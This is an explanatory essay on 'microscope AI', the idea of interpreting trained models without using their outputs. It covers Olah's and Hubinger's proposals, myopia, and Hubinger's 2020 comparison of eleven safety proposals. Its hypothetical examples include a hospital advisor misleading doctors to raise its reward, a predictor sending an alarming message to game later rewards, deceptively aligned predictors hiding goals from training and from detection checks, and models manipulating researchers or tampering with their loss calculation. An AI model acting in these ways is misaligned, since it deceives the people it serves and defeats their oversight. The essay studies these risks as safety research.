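The economic argument starts from what customers want. They use Google Maps to get somewhere, and would rather not drive at all. People also slow tasks down. If they account for a fraction h of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading system's delay, so even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the system's speed.

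A microscope takes even more human time, because people have to study the model before they can make decisions. If that study took 80 percent of the total time, the whole process could run at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast as it originally did. This limit matters a great deal in trading or war, but much less in research that takes years anyway, provided the model contains something worth waiting for.

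Human input may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

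The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to find it to within about one degree. If we can choose our tests, we try 500 degrees first and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If someone else gives us test results at random temperatures, we need on the order of 1,000 to get that close. Gwern cites the general result for a simple problem, where the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε with random data, but only to log(1/ε) with well-chosen data.

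Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that didn't occur in those games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Anyone who wanted to learn superhuman Go from a network would have had to study one that had already learned by acting. Researchers can inspect an agent's internals too, but only after someone has built the agent.

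Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can limit itself to giving information whenever actions don't help. This claim is about the best possible performance with enough training data, not about which system is safer or how efficiently each learns. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and large language models get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text. A predictive model might therefore contain most of what a scientist would want to read, even if an agent could eventually learn more.

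The economic argument has held up better. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

Olah kept some hope for microscopes under two conditions. One was that machine learning researchers would come to value understanding their models over raising benchmark scores. He had plans for bringing this about but acknowledged the difficulty. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, all in one place, which suggested that adding neurons there might improve the network's recognition of curved shapes. But he wrote that someone else had meanwhile added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

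The other condition was that the largest coalition of AI developers be far ahead of its rivals and have very good interpretability tools. It might then be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time. It could use this time to work out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power that its rivals could no longer challenge it.

A head start gives the coalition time to use microscopes even if they are uncompetitive, but the more they slow the coalition down, the less time it has. If the coalition is L months ahead and progresses at a fraction r of its rivals' speed, the rivals catch up after L/(1 − r) months. With a 24-month lead, that is 48 months at half the rivals' speed, but only 32 at a quarter.

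A decisive advantage would also be dangerous. In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its operator immense power, which might be illegitimate and might not serve the common good. A microscope could do the same for its owners if they learned enough from it.

### Turning a network back into code

Even a coalition with plenty of time could use microscopes only if people could understand powerful models. Hubinger wrote that Olah, unlike many others in AI safety, believed very strong interpretability was possible.

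Olah compared interpreting a neural network to reversing the work of a compiler, which turns code that a programmer can read into instructions for a machine. Training produces something like the machine instructions, although nobody ever wrote the readable code. Olah thought researchers could reconstruct such code with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the network. Most other interpretability research aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

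Wei Dai asked in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that faithfulness was a matter of degree. He suggested a working definition under which researchers should be able to replace the original network with the interpretable version without losing any accuracy. They could round some weights and remove others that made no difference.

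This standard is demanding, but meeting it doesn't quite guarantee that the code contains the network's knowledge, which a microscope requires. Two networks can each classify 900 out of 1,000 photographs correctly but get different ones wrong, so their accuracy can match even if they have learned somewhat different things. To show that the code contains the network's knowledge, researchers would also have to compare the code's individual answers, and the steps that lead to them, with the network's.

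Size is the more obvious obstacle. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit researchers in his field had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Filan didn't expect manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale.

Olah gave several reasons for optimism. The same features and circuits often form in different networks, so researchers don't have to start from scratch with each one. Patterns also recur within a network. For example, image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two, so understanding one half gives researchers a good idea of the other. Networks may also have larger structures that researchers can study as a whole, and society might pay for a great deal of human labor if the stakes were high enough. Olah had also pointed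 out in 2019 that many people in 2013 thought it was impossible to really understand vision models. That is a good reason to avoid premature pessimism, but progress on vision doesn't show that the same methods will work on models that plan or use language.

### Would stronger models be clearer?

Olah also had a hypothesis about how interpretability changes as models become more capable, which he liked to draw as a curve.

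| Model | How easy it is to interpret | Olah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as linear regression | Easy | It has a few coefficients with clear meanings |
| More complex but still weak | Hard | It lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs and relies on confused ones |
| Approaching human level | Increasingly easy | Its concepts become crisp and resemble human ones |
| Beyond human level | Increasingly hard | Its concepts are still crisp but become alien to people |

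His evidence for the rise was that better image networks seemed to have clearer concepts. He found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. He could only speculate about the fall at the end. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, he guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand these abstractions with effort, and expected them to be extremely useful to anyone who did. Hubinger thought the fall might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the model.

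The curve is more encouraging for auditing than for microscope AI. An auditor benefits when a model's concepts resemble human ones, because dangerous plans would then be easier to recognize. Someone using microscope AI wants to learn concepts that people don't have, which Olah expected to be the hardest to understand. There may be useful exceptions, since a model could be well below human level in general and still have picked up simple, unknown regularities in a specialized field.

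Filan found the evidence for the curve weak. The classifiers' concepts looked human, but at the time nobody had worked out in detail how the networks constructed them. Unrestricted feature visualization produces meaningless images, which he took as a sign that researchers didn't really know what the neurons represented. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

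Later evidence is mixed. In 2021 Olah described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One responds to the color yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". It is more abstract than the neurons he had found in earlier vision models and is easy to put into words, which fits the rising part of the curve.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a broader test, which went against Olah. People tried to make sense of nine vision models using the two most common interpretability methods. Increasing the size of the model or its training set made no difference, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. The experiments measured only one kind of interpretability, and better methods might find clearer concepts in the same networks. Still, the results count heavily against the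 idea that models become clearer simply by growing, because Olah's own evidence came from a few networks that he knew well.

Developers may get a different result if they design for interpretability from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose internal representations had to be understandable to people, trained with amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of 1,000. All four measures of interpretability improved as computing power increased. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to design a model as a microscope, though it doesn't test Olah's hypothesis about ordinary networks. The constraint could also hinder discovery if it pushes a model towards concepts that people already have.

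## Why would reading a model be safer than using its answers?

Hubinger said little in his 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, about why a microscope would be safer than other kinds of AI, and readers argued about this in the comments. A commenter called Ofer started the discussion by asking whether the post assumed that reinforcement learning agents are more dangerous than models trained only on data. He also wondered whether Olah meant a model kept small or restricted enough to be safe. Other commenters gave several reasons to think microscopes are safe, some of which would apply just as well to a predictive model that people query.

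### One model, two uses

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of past patients. Each record lists symptoms, test results, treatments and outcomes, and the model learns to predict each entry from the ones before it.

A doctor could query this model about a new patient. The model predicts a 0.6 probability of recovery when treatment A is added to the patient's record, and 0.7 when treatment B is added instead. If these predictions are right, the doctor should choose B.

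Now suppose the hospital trains the system further and rewards it whenever a patient recovers after it has given advice. The doctors' reactions now affect the reward. They follow a recommendation of A nine times out of ten, but they distrust B and follow that recommendation only half the time. Otherwise they use a standard treatment, with a recovery rate of 0.4. The chances of recovery are then:

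recommend A: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

recommend B: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The system gets a higher reward for recommending A, although B is the better treatment. It could get an even higher reward by recommending B and exaggerating B's benefits. If doctors then followed the advice nine times out of ten, the chance of recovery would rise to 0.67. Everyone approves of the goal, but it gives the system an incentive to mislead the doctors.

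Researchers could instead inspect the original model. They might find a feature that responds to an old infection combined with a low level of some blood protein, and that strongly raises the predicted risk of relapse. This suggests that the infection damages whatever produces the protein. The researchers could look for the damage in tissue samples and, if they found it, run a trial of a drug that repairs it. The finding might be wrong, and it would come too late for a patient who needs treatment today. But nobody trained the model to make the finding persuasive, and the researchers can test it before anyone relies on it.

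### Ignoring the effects of an answer

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argued in the comments that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the AI doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. A system that doesn't predict how doctors will react to its advice can't choose the advice to influence them, so Byrnes thought this feature ruled out manipulation and deceit.

He added that agents can't have this feature, because a robot can't vacuum a floor without modeling what its motors will do. Oracles may or may not have it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had imagined one that chooses its outputs to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. Even with that goal, it chooses its words for their effect on someone, much like the hospital's second system.

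Byrnes counted microscopes as oracles in a broad sense, since people use both to answer questions. He thought the safest design was to train a model of the world first and have people build the interface to it separately. Training would then never shape the answers to suit the people who receive them. This left open which training procedure is safe and what interface to build.

He thought interpretability tools were about as good an option as any for the interface. He hoped they would eventually show how causes and effects fit together in the model, and even let users search for a chain of causes leading to a result they want. Hubinger replied that Olah's team was working on things like this. Such a search would be very useful, but it would also give people finished plans. That brings back some of the risks of querying a tool, though people would at least have designed the search themselves.

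Hubinger also told Byrnes that he wanted myopia to do exactly this: make a system ignore the consequences of its outputs. A myopic system chooses its outputs by a fixed standard, not by their later consequences. The idea was still vague in 2019. In *Partial Agency*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski listed other names for it, including "stop-gradients" and his own "directionality", and wrote that each suggested a different way to make it precise.

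Demski later suggested describing a system's goal by the weight fₙ(i) that each decision n gives to each reward i. In the strictest form of myopia, this weight is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so only reward n counts for decision n.

For example, suppose a model makes eleven predictions in a row and gets one point for each correct one. If it predicts honestly, the first has a 90 percent chance of being right and each of the next ten has a 60 percent chance. Its first prediction could instead be a strange message that is certain to be wrong but alarms the staff into replacing the remaining data with zeros, which are easy to predict.

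| First output | Expected points now | Expected points from the next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prediction | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Alarming message | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the system counts all the rewards equally when making its first decision, it chooses the alarming message, which earns a total of 10 against 6.9 for the honest prediction. A strictly myopic system compares only the immediate rewards, 0.9 for the honest prediction and 0 for the alarming message, so it makes the honest prediction.

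Hubinger wanted something stronger than this. In an exchange with Demski, he distinguished between goals about the state of the world, goals about the system's own experience, and goals about its output, and thought only the last kind might be safe. Demski worried that this restriction excluded very little, because any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on the expected value of its consequences.

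The hospital's figures of 0.58 and 0.55 are scores of this kind. Each is for one of the two possible recommendations, but its calculation includes how the doctors would react. Hubinger agreed with the objection and suggested that the standard must not depend on the consequences of the output. The figures of 0.6 and 0.7 meet this requirement because they depend only on what the treatments do.

The distinction is clear when someone has written out the calculation, but nobody has done this for a trained network. A training objective that rewards each prediction separately doesn't prove that the network is myopic inside, so researchers would have to inspect it to find out. Even a myopic predictor could make predictions that come true because people hear them, as Hubinger acknowledged, though this matters less if people never use its predictions.

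### Does a microscope need an incentive?

The commenter Gurkenglas gave a different reason for thinking microscopes are safe. An oracle has to answer questions, so its developers must give it some incentive to answer well. A microscope only has to form an internal model of what people show it, and people then read that model. In Gurkenglas's words, microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah wrote that this matched his own reasons.

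Good incentives are hard to design. Rewarding answers that doctors like encourages the model to be persuasive, and the hospital can't simply reward correct answers to its most important questions, because nobody knows those answers yet. With a microscope, the hospital could train the model on entries it already has and then look inside the model for those answers.

Ofer replied that developers have to train a microscope somehow, and that the training also rewards useful answers. A model trained on text, for instance, is rewarded for correctly answering which word comes next. He concluded that a microscope differs from other models only in what people do with it after training.

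Ofer was right that prediction involves an incentive, but that incentive is different from an incentive to please someone. Suppose that 70 percent of patients like this one recovered, and the model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it predicts recovery with a probability of 0.7, its average score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61. If it predicts 0.9, the average falls to about −0.76. The doctors' opinions don't affect either number. If the score were the doctors' approval, and they liked good news, 0.9 might score higher.

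This supports a weaker version of Gurkenglas's claim. Training rewards a predictor for its outputs, but not necessarily for their effect on people. The phrase "cannot help but understand" is also too strong, because training rewards understanding only as far as it improves predictions, and superficial cues are sometimes enough for that.

Gurkenglas also claimed that even an unaligned microscope would be useful, because a system with almost any goal benefits from an accurate picture of the world. Such a system would be safer if people learned a great deal from it while telling it almost nothing, because it then couldn't tailor an attack to human weaknesses. Gurkenglas imagined training an AI on an abstract game, perhaps Nomic, in which players change the rules as they play. People would never see the AI do anything outside the game, but they could study it to learn how to design AI.

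Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would be much less useful. An AI that has only seen a game won't understand what causes Alzheimer's disease, though it could probably still learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm.

A hospital's blood tests and diagnoses contain a lot of information about disease but little about the researchers who might inspect a model trained on them. A large language model, by contrast, learns from text that covers persuasion, computer security and AI research. Limiting what a model knows about people is therefore most practical in specialized sciences and much less practical for a general model, which needs broad data to be useful across many fields.

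### Training method or later use?

Olah answered Ofer's original question by saying that reinforcement learning raises more accident concerns. Hubinger agreed that learning from data seemed much safer, but said there were still concerns. A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting, so it can cause damage before it has learned what to avoid, and its actions change the data it learns from next. A predictor trained on a fixed collection of records can't change those records by making predictions.

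Another commenter didn't see why this should matter for microscopes, because a system trained by reinforcement learning only has to be an agent during training. After training, developers could disconnect it from whatever it controlled and study what it had learned.

This objection is correct about what counts as a microscope, if the word refers to how people use a model. There are also good reasons to inspect agents such as AlphaGo, which learned things by playing that human games couldn't have taught it. But disconnecting an agent afterwards does nothing about the risks of training it. The training method and the later use each contribute to safety:

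| How developers train the model | If people use its outputs | If people only inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fixed data | Training is less risky, but people may rely on answers they can't check | Training is less risky, and people can test findings before acting |
| Acting for rewards | Training is riskier, and the system may choose outputs for their effects | Training is just as risky, but the system no longer acts |

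Because microscopes are defined by their use, Ofer concluded that developers should build them only with safe training procedures. They shouldn't assume that promising to ignore a model's outputs makes it safe to train models of any capability.

### What could go wrong before anyone uses the model?

In *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, Byrnes had already considered how training a predictor might go wrong. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, such as the next word of a text. Byrnes worried about interactive environments, in which the model's outputs or internal states affect its later inputs. Training on a fixed set of documents in a fixed order isn't interactive.

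Developers might create an interactive environment on purpose, for example by asking a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then training it on articles about that material. They might also create one by accident if they watched the model's predictions during training and reacted to a strange message. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone inspects the model's internal logs and restarts it with different inputs because of what the logs show. Inspection can therefore let a model's internals influence its later data, even if nobody uses its predictions.

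A commenter replied that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, wouldn't reward a model for exploiting this influence. After each prediction, the method adjusts the parameters to make the data that actually came next more likely. In the example with eleven predictions, the alarming message is wrong when the model produces it, so training makes the model less likely to produce it again, even though the data that follows is easier to predict.

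Byrnes agreed that gradient descent doesn't reward manipulation as such, but thought manipulation could arise as a side effect of something it does reward. For example, recognizing that a commercial break is starting helps predict the next frame of a television broadcast, but it also implies a prediction about the next few minutes.

Suppose a model rates some output X as likely and some later situation Y as unlikely, and then works out that X would cause Y. It should now rate Y as more likely. If it rates X as less likely instead, the consequences of an output are influencing whether the model produces it. Byrnes pointed out that people make this mistake all the time. He expected models to avoid it more often than not, but couldn't see how to guarantee that they always would.

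The critics had the stronger case about ordinary training. Byrnes's mechanism depends on errors, and occasional errors wouldn't necessarily produce a consistent strategy. One commenter also said such manipulation didn't seem to occur in the systems of the time. Another found Byrnes's concern worth studying but wasn't convinced that training would favor strategic behavior.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes recalled that in his first attempt at original work on AI safety, he had assumed that purely predictive training might be enough for a safe AGI.

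Deceptive alignment is a more serious problem for that hope than occasional errors. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argued that a deceptively aligned predictor could have almost any goal. It could protect that goal during training by predicting well, because gradient descent would then have no bad predictions to correct. It wouldn't need to send strange messages or exploit its hardware. Whether a predictor would develop such a goal is a separate question. Ofer later asked, in *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, how a microscope that did no internal search could estimate whether Apple's engineers would overcome a technical challenge.

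If people never use such a model's outputs, it loses the most obvious opportunity to act on its goal after training, but it might still influence the people who read its internals. In the 2019 discussion, a reply to the idea of inspecting a disconnected agent warned that the agent might manipulate researchers if they ever looked at its learned parameters. The reply added that a very capable system might find a way to affect the world through the computer's hardware, and that there could be many other risks nobody yet understood.

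These dangers are speculative. To manipulate readers through its parameters, a model would have to influence how the learning algorithm sets them and anticipate which tools the readers will use. That seems much harder than writing a persuasive answer. A more practical concern, also from the reply, is that an agent allowed to act where people can watch it may show its faults while it is still weak, whereas faults in a model that is never allowed to act may go unnoticed until it is far more capable.

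Byrnes also doubted that isolation would completely solve the problem. He half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, with encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. After training, people would cut the power, dig out the computer and inspect the model. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left manipulative traps on its hard drive. He was still generally optimistic that a safe training procedure exists.

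A predictor learning from the hospital's records produces probabilities, which the training program compares with the next entry. Developers can limit the probabilities to this use by giving the model no tools and fixing the data and its order before training starts. They can also wait until training is over to inspect the model, so that nothing they find can change its training data.

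## What did the 2020 proposal say, and how did it judge itself?

Hubinger returned to microscope AI in his 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, published as a forum post in May and a paper in December. Most earlier work had examined one proposal at a time and focused on outer alignment. Hubinger compared the proposals side by side and gave each one a plan for inner alignment as well. He warned that the people who proposed the ideas might not endorse his versions of them. His microscope AI is stricter than the one in the 2019 post.

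### The two steps

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand. Throughout training, inspect the model with transparency tools to make sure that it does no optimization.
2. Find out with the same tools what the model has learned about the data, and let this knowledge guide human decisions.

"Optimization" here means the internal search that makes a model a mesa-optimizer, not the learning algorithm's search for good parameters. If the tools show that the model has started to search, the developers stop. They aim to avoid mesa-optimizers altogether, so they don't have to determine whether a mesa-optimizer's goal is good.

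While the hospital's model of patient records learned to predict the entries, researchers would repeatedly inspect the network for any part that generates and compares options. If they found none by the end of training, they would start looking for what the network had learned about relapses.

The check during training is new. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* placed inspecting a model for dangers under auditing, which was separate from microscope AI.

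Hubinger explained why the timing of inspection matters when he discussed another proposal, in which developers train an agent with reinforcement learning and inspect it before deployment. He thought a late inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned the wrong goal, such as the maze agent that heads for red objects. He doubted that it would catch a deceptive model, which might try to trick the tools. He thought developers would probably have to prevent deception from arising by building the checks into training. Hubinger still held this view in a 2021 interview, where he said that Olah leaned more towards an independent check after training.

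Byrnes had worried that inspecting a model during training could let its internals influence its later training data. Hubinger's rule limits this influence because the developers respond to a bad result by stopping training rather than changing the data. But they will presumably start again with a new model, and repeated attempts favor models that pass the check, whether or not they are harmless.

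Tools that detect optimizers give much less protection if optimizers are common. Suppose the tools catch nine out of ten optimizers and raise no false alarms. If 50 of 100 training runs produce an optimizer, 50 harmless models pass along with 5 missed optimizers, so about 9 percent of the models that pass are optimizers. If 90 of the 100 runs produce an optimizer, only 10 harmless models pass along with 9 missed optimizers, so nearly half of the models that pass are dangerous.

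### One set of tools, two jobs

The same tools therefore have to both extract knowledge and guard against optimization. Extraction can partly succeed, as when a network has learned ten facts about a disease that are new to researchers and they find three of them. But guarding against optimization requires showing that the network does none, which means accounting for the whole network.

If researchers misread a feature and wrongly conclude that an old infection causes relapses, tissue samples or a trial can correct them. But no experiment on patients will reveal that they have overlooked a search process in the network. The guard also has to work on half-trained networks, whose features may still be changing, while the reader can wait for the finished model.

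The two jobs can fail together. If researchers can't interpret some part of the network with their tools, they lose whatever knowledge it holds and can't rule out that it is searching. Better tools would help with both jobs, but success at extraction is weak evidence that the check for search works, because researchers could find hundreds of correct facts in a network and still miss the part that matters for safety.

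A commenter on the forum post found the phrase "transparency tools" vague, and pointed out that someone has to specify what counts as success for such a tool, which can go wrong just as specifying a training objective can. Hubinger had already named better transparency as an open problem in the same discussion, and noted that all 11 proposals need some interpretability for inner alignment. Microscope AI depends on interpretability more than the others do, because its tools also have to extract the useful knowledge from the model.

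### Does the model stay undeployed?

In 2019 Hubinger wrote of learning about the world "without directly taking actions in it", and said that a microscope's usefulness wouldn't come from its output. In 2020 he wrote that microscope AI forgoes agents that act directly in the world, and that its purpose is to inform important decisions rather than to build systems that make them. Hubinger didn't say in either text that the model must never be deployed, though people often summarize microscope AI that way.

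The summary is fair if "deployed" means that people use the model's outputs or actions, but misleading if it suggests that nobody runs the model. Training requires the model to make predictions, and most methods for studying features also involve feeding it inputs and recording what happens inside.

The summary also does not rule out deploying systems built from the model's knowledge. Under the 2019 text, automated processes as well as people could apply the insights. A hospital could, for instance, turn a finding about relapses into a program that orders blood tests. The 2020 procedure refers only to human decisions, although Hubinger also suggested that the knowledge might help people build other systems safely. Those systems could act in the world even if the original model never did.

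### Four criteria

Hubinger judged every proposal by outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. He included competitiveness because doing nothing would be perfectly safe but would leave the world as it was. A good proposal should also reduce the overall danger, for example by producing a system that can help with alignment research.

Training competitiveness asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could afford the method without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness asks whether the finished product could do the jobs for which people want AGI. His verdicts on microscope AI were:

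| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Probably not aligned in the limit of perfect prediction, though possibly fine in practice |
| Inner alignment | Avoids many of the worst problems if people can detect and prevent all optimization inside the model |
| Training competitiveness | Powerful predictors are probably affordable, but the cost of extracting their knowledge is unknown |
| Performance competitiveness | Very uncertain, and best where people make a few important decisions |

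The assessment of outer alignment relies on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the universal prior, an idealized rule of prediction, is malign. The assessment of inner alignment depends on whether people can distinguish modeling from optimization at all, which Hubinger considered an open question.

One reader doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness were different, since more training usually improves performance. Others replied that most systems eventually stop improving, and that training is a one-time expense while poor performance lasts. Microscope AI gives another reason to separate them. More training may give people more to learn from a network, but what they learn can't itself perform a physical task such as threading a needle.

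### Cheap to train, perhaps expensive to read

To assess training competitiveness, Hubinger asked whether training a predictor is a competitive way to extract useful information from a data set. He thought the training itself was likely to be competitive, given the success of predictive models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. That evidence is now dated, since GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was already more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

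Hubinger's expectation about training has held up well. Most assistants and agents now start out as large predictors, so a team building a microscope would pay for little that its rivals don't also pay for. It could also skip the reinforcement learning that often follows. Elsewhere in the overview, Hubinger noted that reinforcement learning in complicated environments can be very expensive, because the system has to gather a lot of data by acting. He added that this saving is irrelevant if predictors can't become powerful enough without such training.

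Hubinger left open how much work extraction would take because that depends on the available tools. He counted this work under training competitiveness, which makes sense because the product of microscope AI is knowledge, and that product isn't finished until someone has extracted it from the trained network. Suppose a team is 12 months ahead of rivals that train their models equally fast and use their models' answers immediately. The team keeps 8 months of its lead if extraction takes 4 months, but falls a year behind if it takes two years.

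The check in step one could also make the schedule unworkable. In discussing another proposal, Hubinger pointed out that a method isn't competitive if its models rarely pass the safety check. The same applies to microscope AI, because if every powerful predictor does some optimization, a good detector would stop every training run and leave the developers with no model to study.

### A few important decisions

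Hubinger called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark" about microscope AI. It depends on whether better human understanding, without any AI agents, is enough for the jobs people would otherwise give to advanced AI.

He expected microscope AI to be of little help with fine motor control. He also ruled out large numbers of small decisions, because hiring people to make them would cost too much. For example, if a person earned 50 euros an hour and needed six minutes to judge whether an online post breaks the rules, each decision would cost 5 euros, and a million posts a day would cost 5 million euros a day. By contrast, a company deciding where to build a 500-million-euro factory would spend only 100,000 euros on 2,000 hours of study at the same rate, or 0.02 percent of the factory's price.

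Hubinger therefore thought microscope AI had its best chance if people mainly wanted AGI for high-level decisions, such as those involved in a chief executive's work or in AI research. People make few enough of these decisions that keeping a human involved adds little burden, and better knowledge might make that human competitive with an AI. Customers or business partners might also pay extra for a human decision-maker, perhaps because they find it easier to negotiate with one.

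The chief executive is a better example than AI research. Choosing a research direction is a high-level decision, but testing it involves many small decisions while writing code, running experiments and fixing errors. A microscope could improve the choice of direction, but rivals using agents could do the rest of the work much faster.

People can sometimes get around the limit on small decisions, because they need to learn a general rule only once. If researchers learned which features of a post best predict that it breaks the rules, they could write them into a simple filter that checks a million posts a day. Hubinger had this kind of system in mind when he wrote that microscope AI might provide the knowledge to build systems for other tasks. This approach works only if the knowledge is simple enough to write down, and much of what a large network does may not be.

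### Avoiding agents or avoiding people

The next proposal in the overview, STEM AI, addresses a different danger, that a model could trick people. Developers train the model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure its reasoning stays within those fields. A model that has very little information about people should be much less able to trick them. Microscope AI doesn't restrict its training data this way.

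STEM AI is easier to use, because people can ask the model to solve problems. Hubinger thought that solving protein folding or developing nanotechnology might bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI. But he judged that the best possible STEM AI would probably conflict with people while pursuing its goals, so it is likely not outer aligned either. Restricting its subject matter isn't quite enough for inner alignment, since the model could create other models that reason about the outside world. Developers would still have to prevent all mesa-optimization, as in microscope AI, or ensure that any optimization is myopic.

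Commenters doubted that science can be separated from people so easily. One suspected that useful science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model humans or be bad at science. Another repeated an argument he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch, that predicting the planets' paths far into the future also requires predicting our civilization, because we might move them.

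Hubinger's main worry was that STEM AI can't help with alignment. Its safety comes from not modeling people, but aligning AI with people requires modeling them. The technology it produces might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. He wrote that every other proposal on the list, which includes microscope AI, could be used for alignment work.

The two ideas are compatible. A hospital could train a predictor on blood chemistry alone, check it for optimization, and inspect it without using its answers. The hospital would then have the protections and limits of both proposals.

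### Keeping the system in use

Most of the other proposals keep a trained system in use and try to make it trustworthy. In the first, developers train agents in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, then inspect them for dangerous behavior. Hubinger worried that such agents might cooperate with each other but not with people.

Several proposals use amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate these assisted answers, and the person then works with the improved model. In one version, the person periodically inspects the current model for deception with help from an earlier copy. Once trained, the model can answer large numbers of questions by itself, so Hubinger thought amplification could handle small decisions that microscope AI can't.

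With microscope AI, the tools only have to show whether the model is doing any optimization. Overseers of a working system may have to accept some optimization and judge whether it is dangerous, which is harder, although verifying myopia might make it easier. In exchange, they get a system that can do the work itself.

Developers can also apply microscope AI's safeguard to part of a larger system. In narrow reward modeling, as Hubinger describes it, one model learns from human feedback to score behavior, and an agent learns to earn high scores. He suggested checking that the scoring model performs no optimization, "as in microscope AI", and that the agent is myopic. Because the agent still acts, this avoids only some of the dangers that microscope AI does.

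### How readers received it

The forum's editors featured the post, and one reader later called it his standard reference for explaining alignment strategies to newcomers. Readers mostly discussed amplification, the criteria and the post as a whole. Microscope AI got little attention, though one commenter wrote that the idea was new to him and that he liked the intuition behind it.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the post in his Alignment Newsletter. He counted seven of the 11 proposals as variations on one pattern, which combines a method such as amplification or debate with a technique for making the result robust. He described microscope AI separately, as training AI systems to understand vast quantities of data and then looking inside them for insights. He wrote that the approach would eliminate "a large swath of potential bad outcomes" because the system wouldn't act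 in the world.

Shah's short description in the newsletter left out the check for optimization, so readers who knew the proposal only from there would have thought its safety came entirely from not letting the model act. He acknowledged that he had skipped the analysis of each proposal on the four criteria, which came to 44 verdicts.

In the 2021 interview, Hubinger said that none of the proposals had a really strong case for meeting all four criteria.

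Shah was glad the post existed because no single article had previously given a full picture of even one proposal. But he disagreed with judging outer alignment by how a perfect model would behave. He argued that in the real world, the best way to minimize almost any error score might be to tamper with the program that calculates the score so that it always reports zero. By that standard, nearly every training objective would look bad, including ones that work well in practice.

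## Would a perfect predictor be safe?

Hubinger concluded that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, even though it trains a model only to predict accurately. He based this on the predictor with the lowest possible loss (the penalty for errors), which he thought might still contain a deceptive optimizer.

A perfect record could hide such a thing because past data don't determine what comes next. Two models can both fit every entry in a hospital's records and still make different predictions about the next patient, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same reward in the training mazes. A predictor therefore needs some way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Paul Christiano's argument is about the universal prior, an idealized way of choosing.

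### Weighing every program

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. As *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains, the weight of an explanation depends on the length of its shortest encoding. If that length is L bits, then:

weight = 2⁻ᴸ

Each program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each of its bits. To make a prediction, we discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far and average the remaining programs' predictions by weight.

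Suppose the data so far are 0101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so the first counts 16 times as much. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 16/17, or about 94 percent.

The weight doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu points out that this leads to a strange notion of simplicity. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type next. A program that simulates the entire universe from the beginning may be shorter than one that simulates only the person's surroundings, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now.

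### A civilization inside a short program

Christiano set out his argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagined people who record data with a camera, predict the next data with the universal prior, and use the predictions to make economically important decisions. The intended explanation of the data consists of the laws of physics and a description of where the camera is and how it works. That description could be long, because the camera could be in a great many places in the universe.

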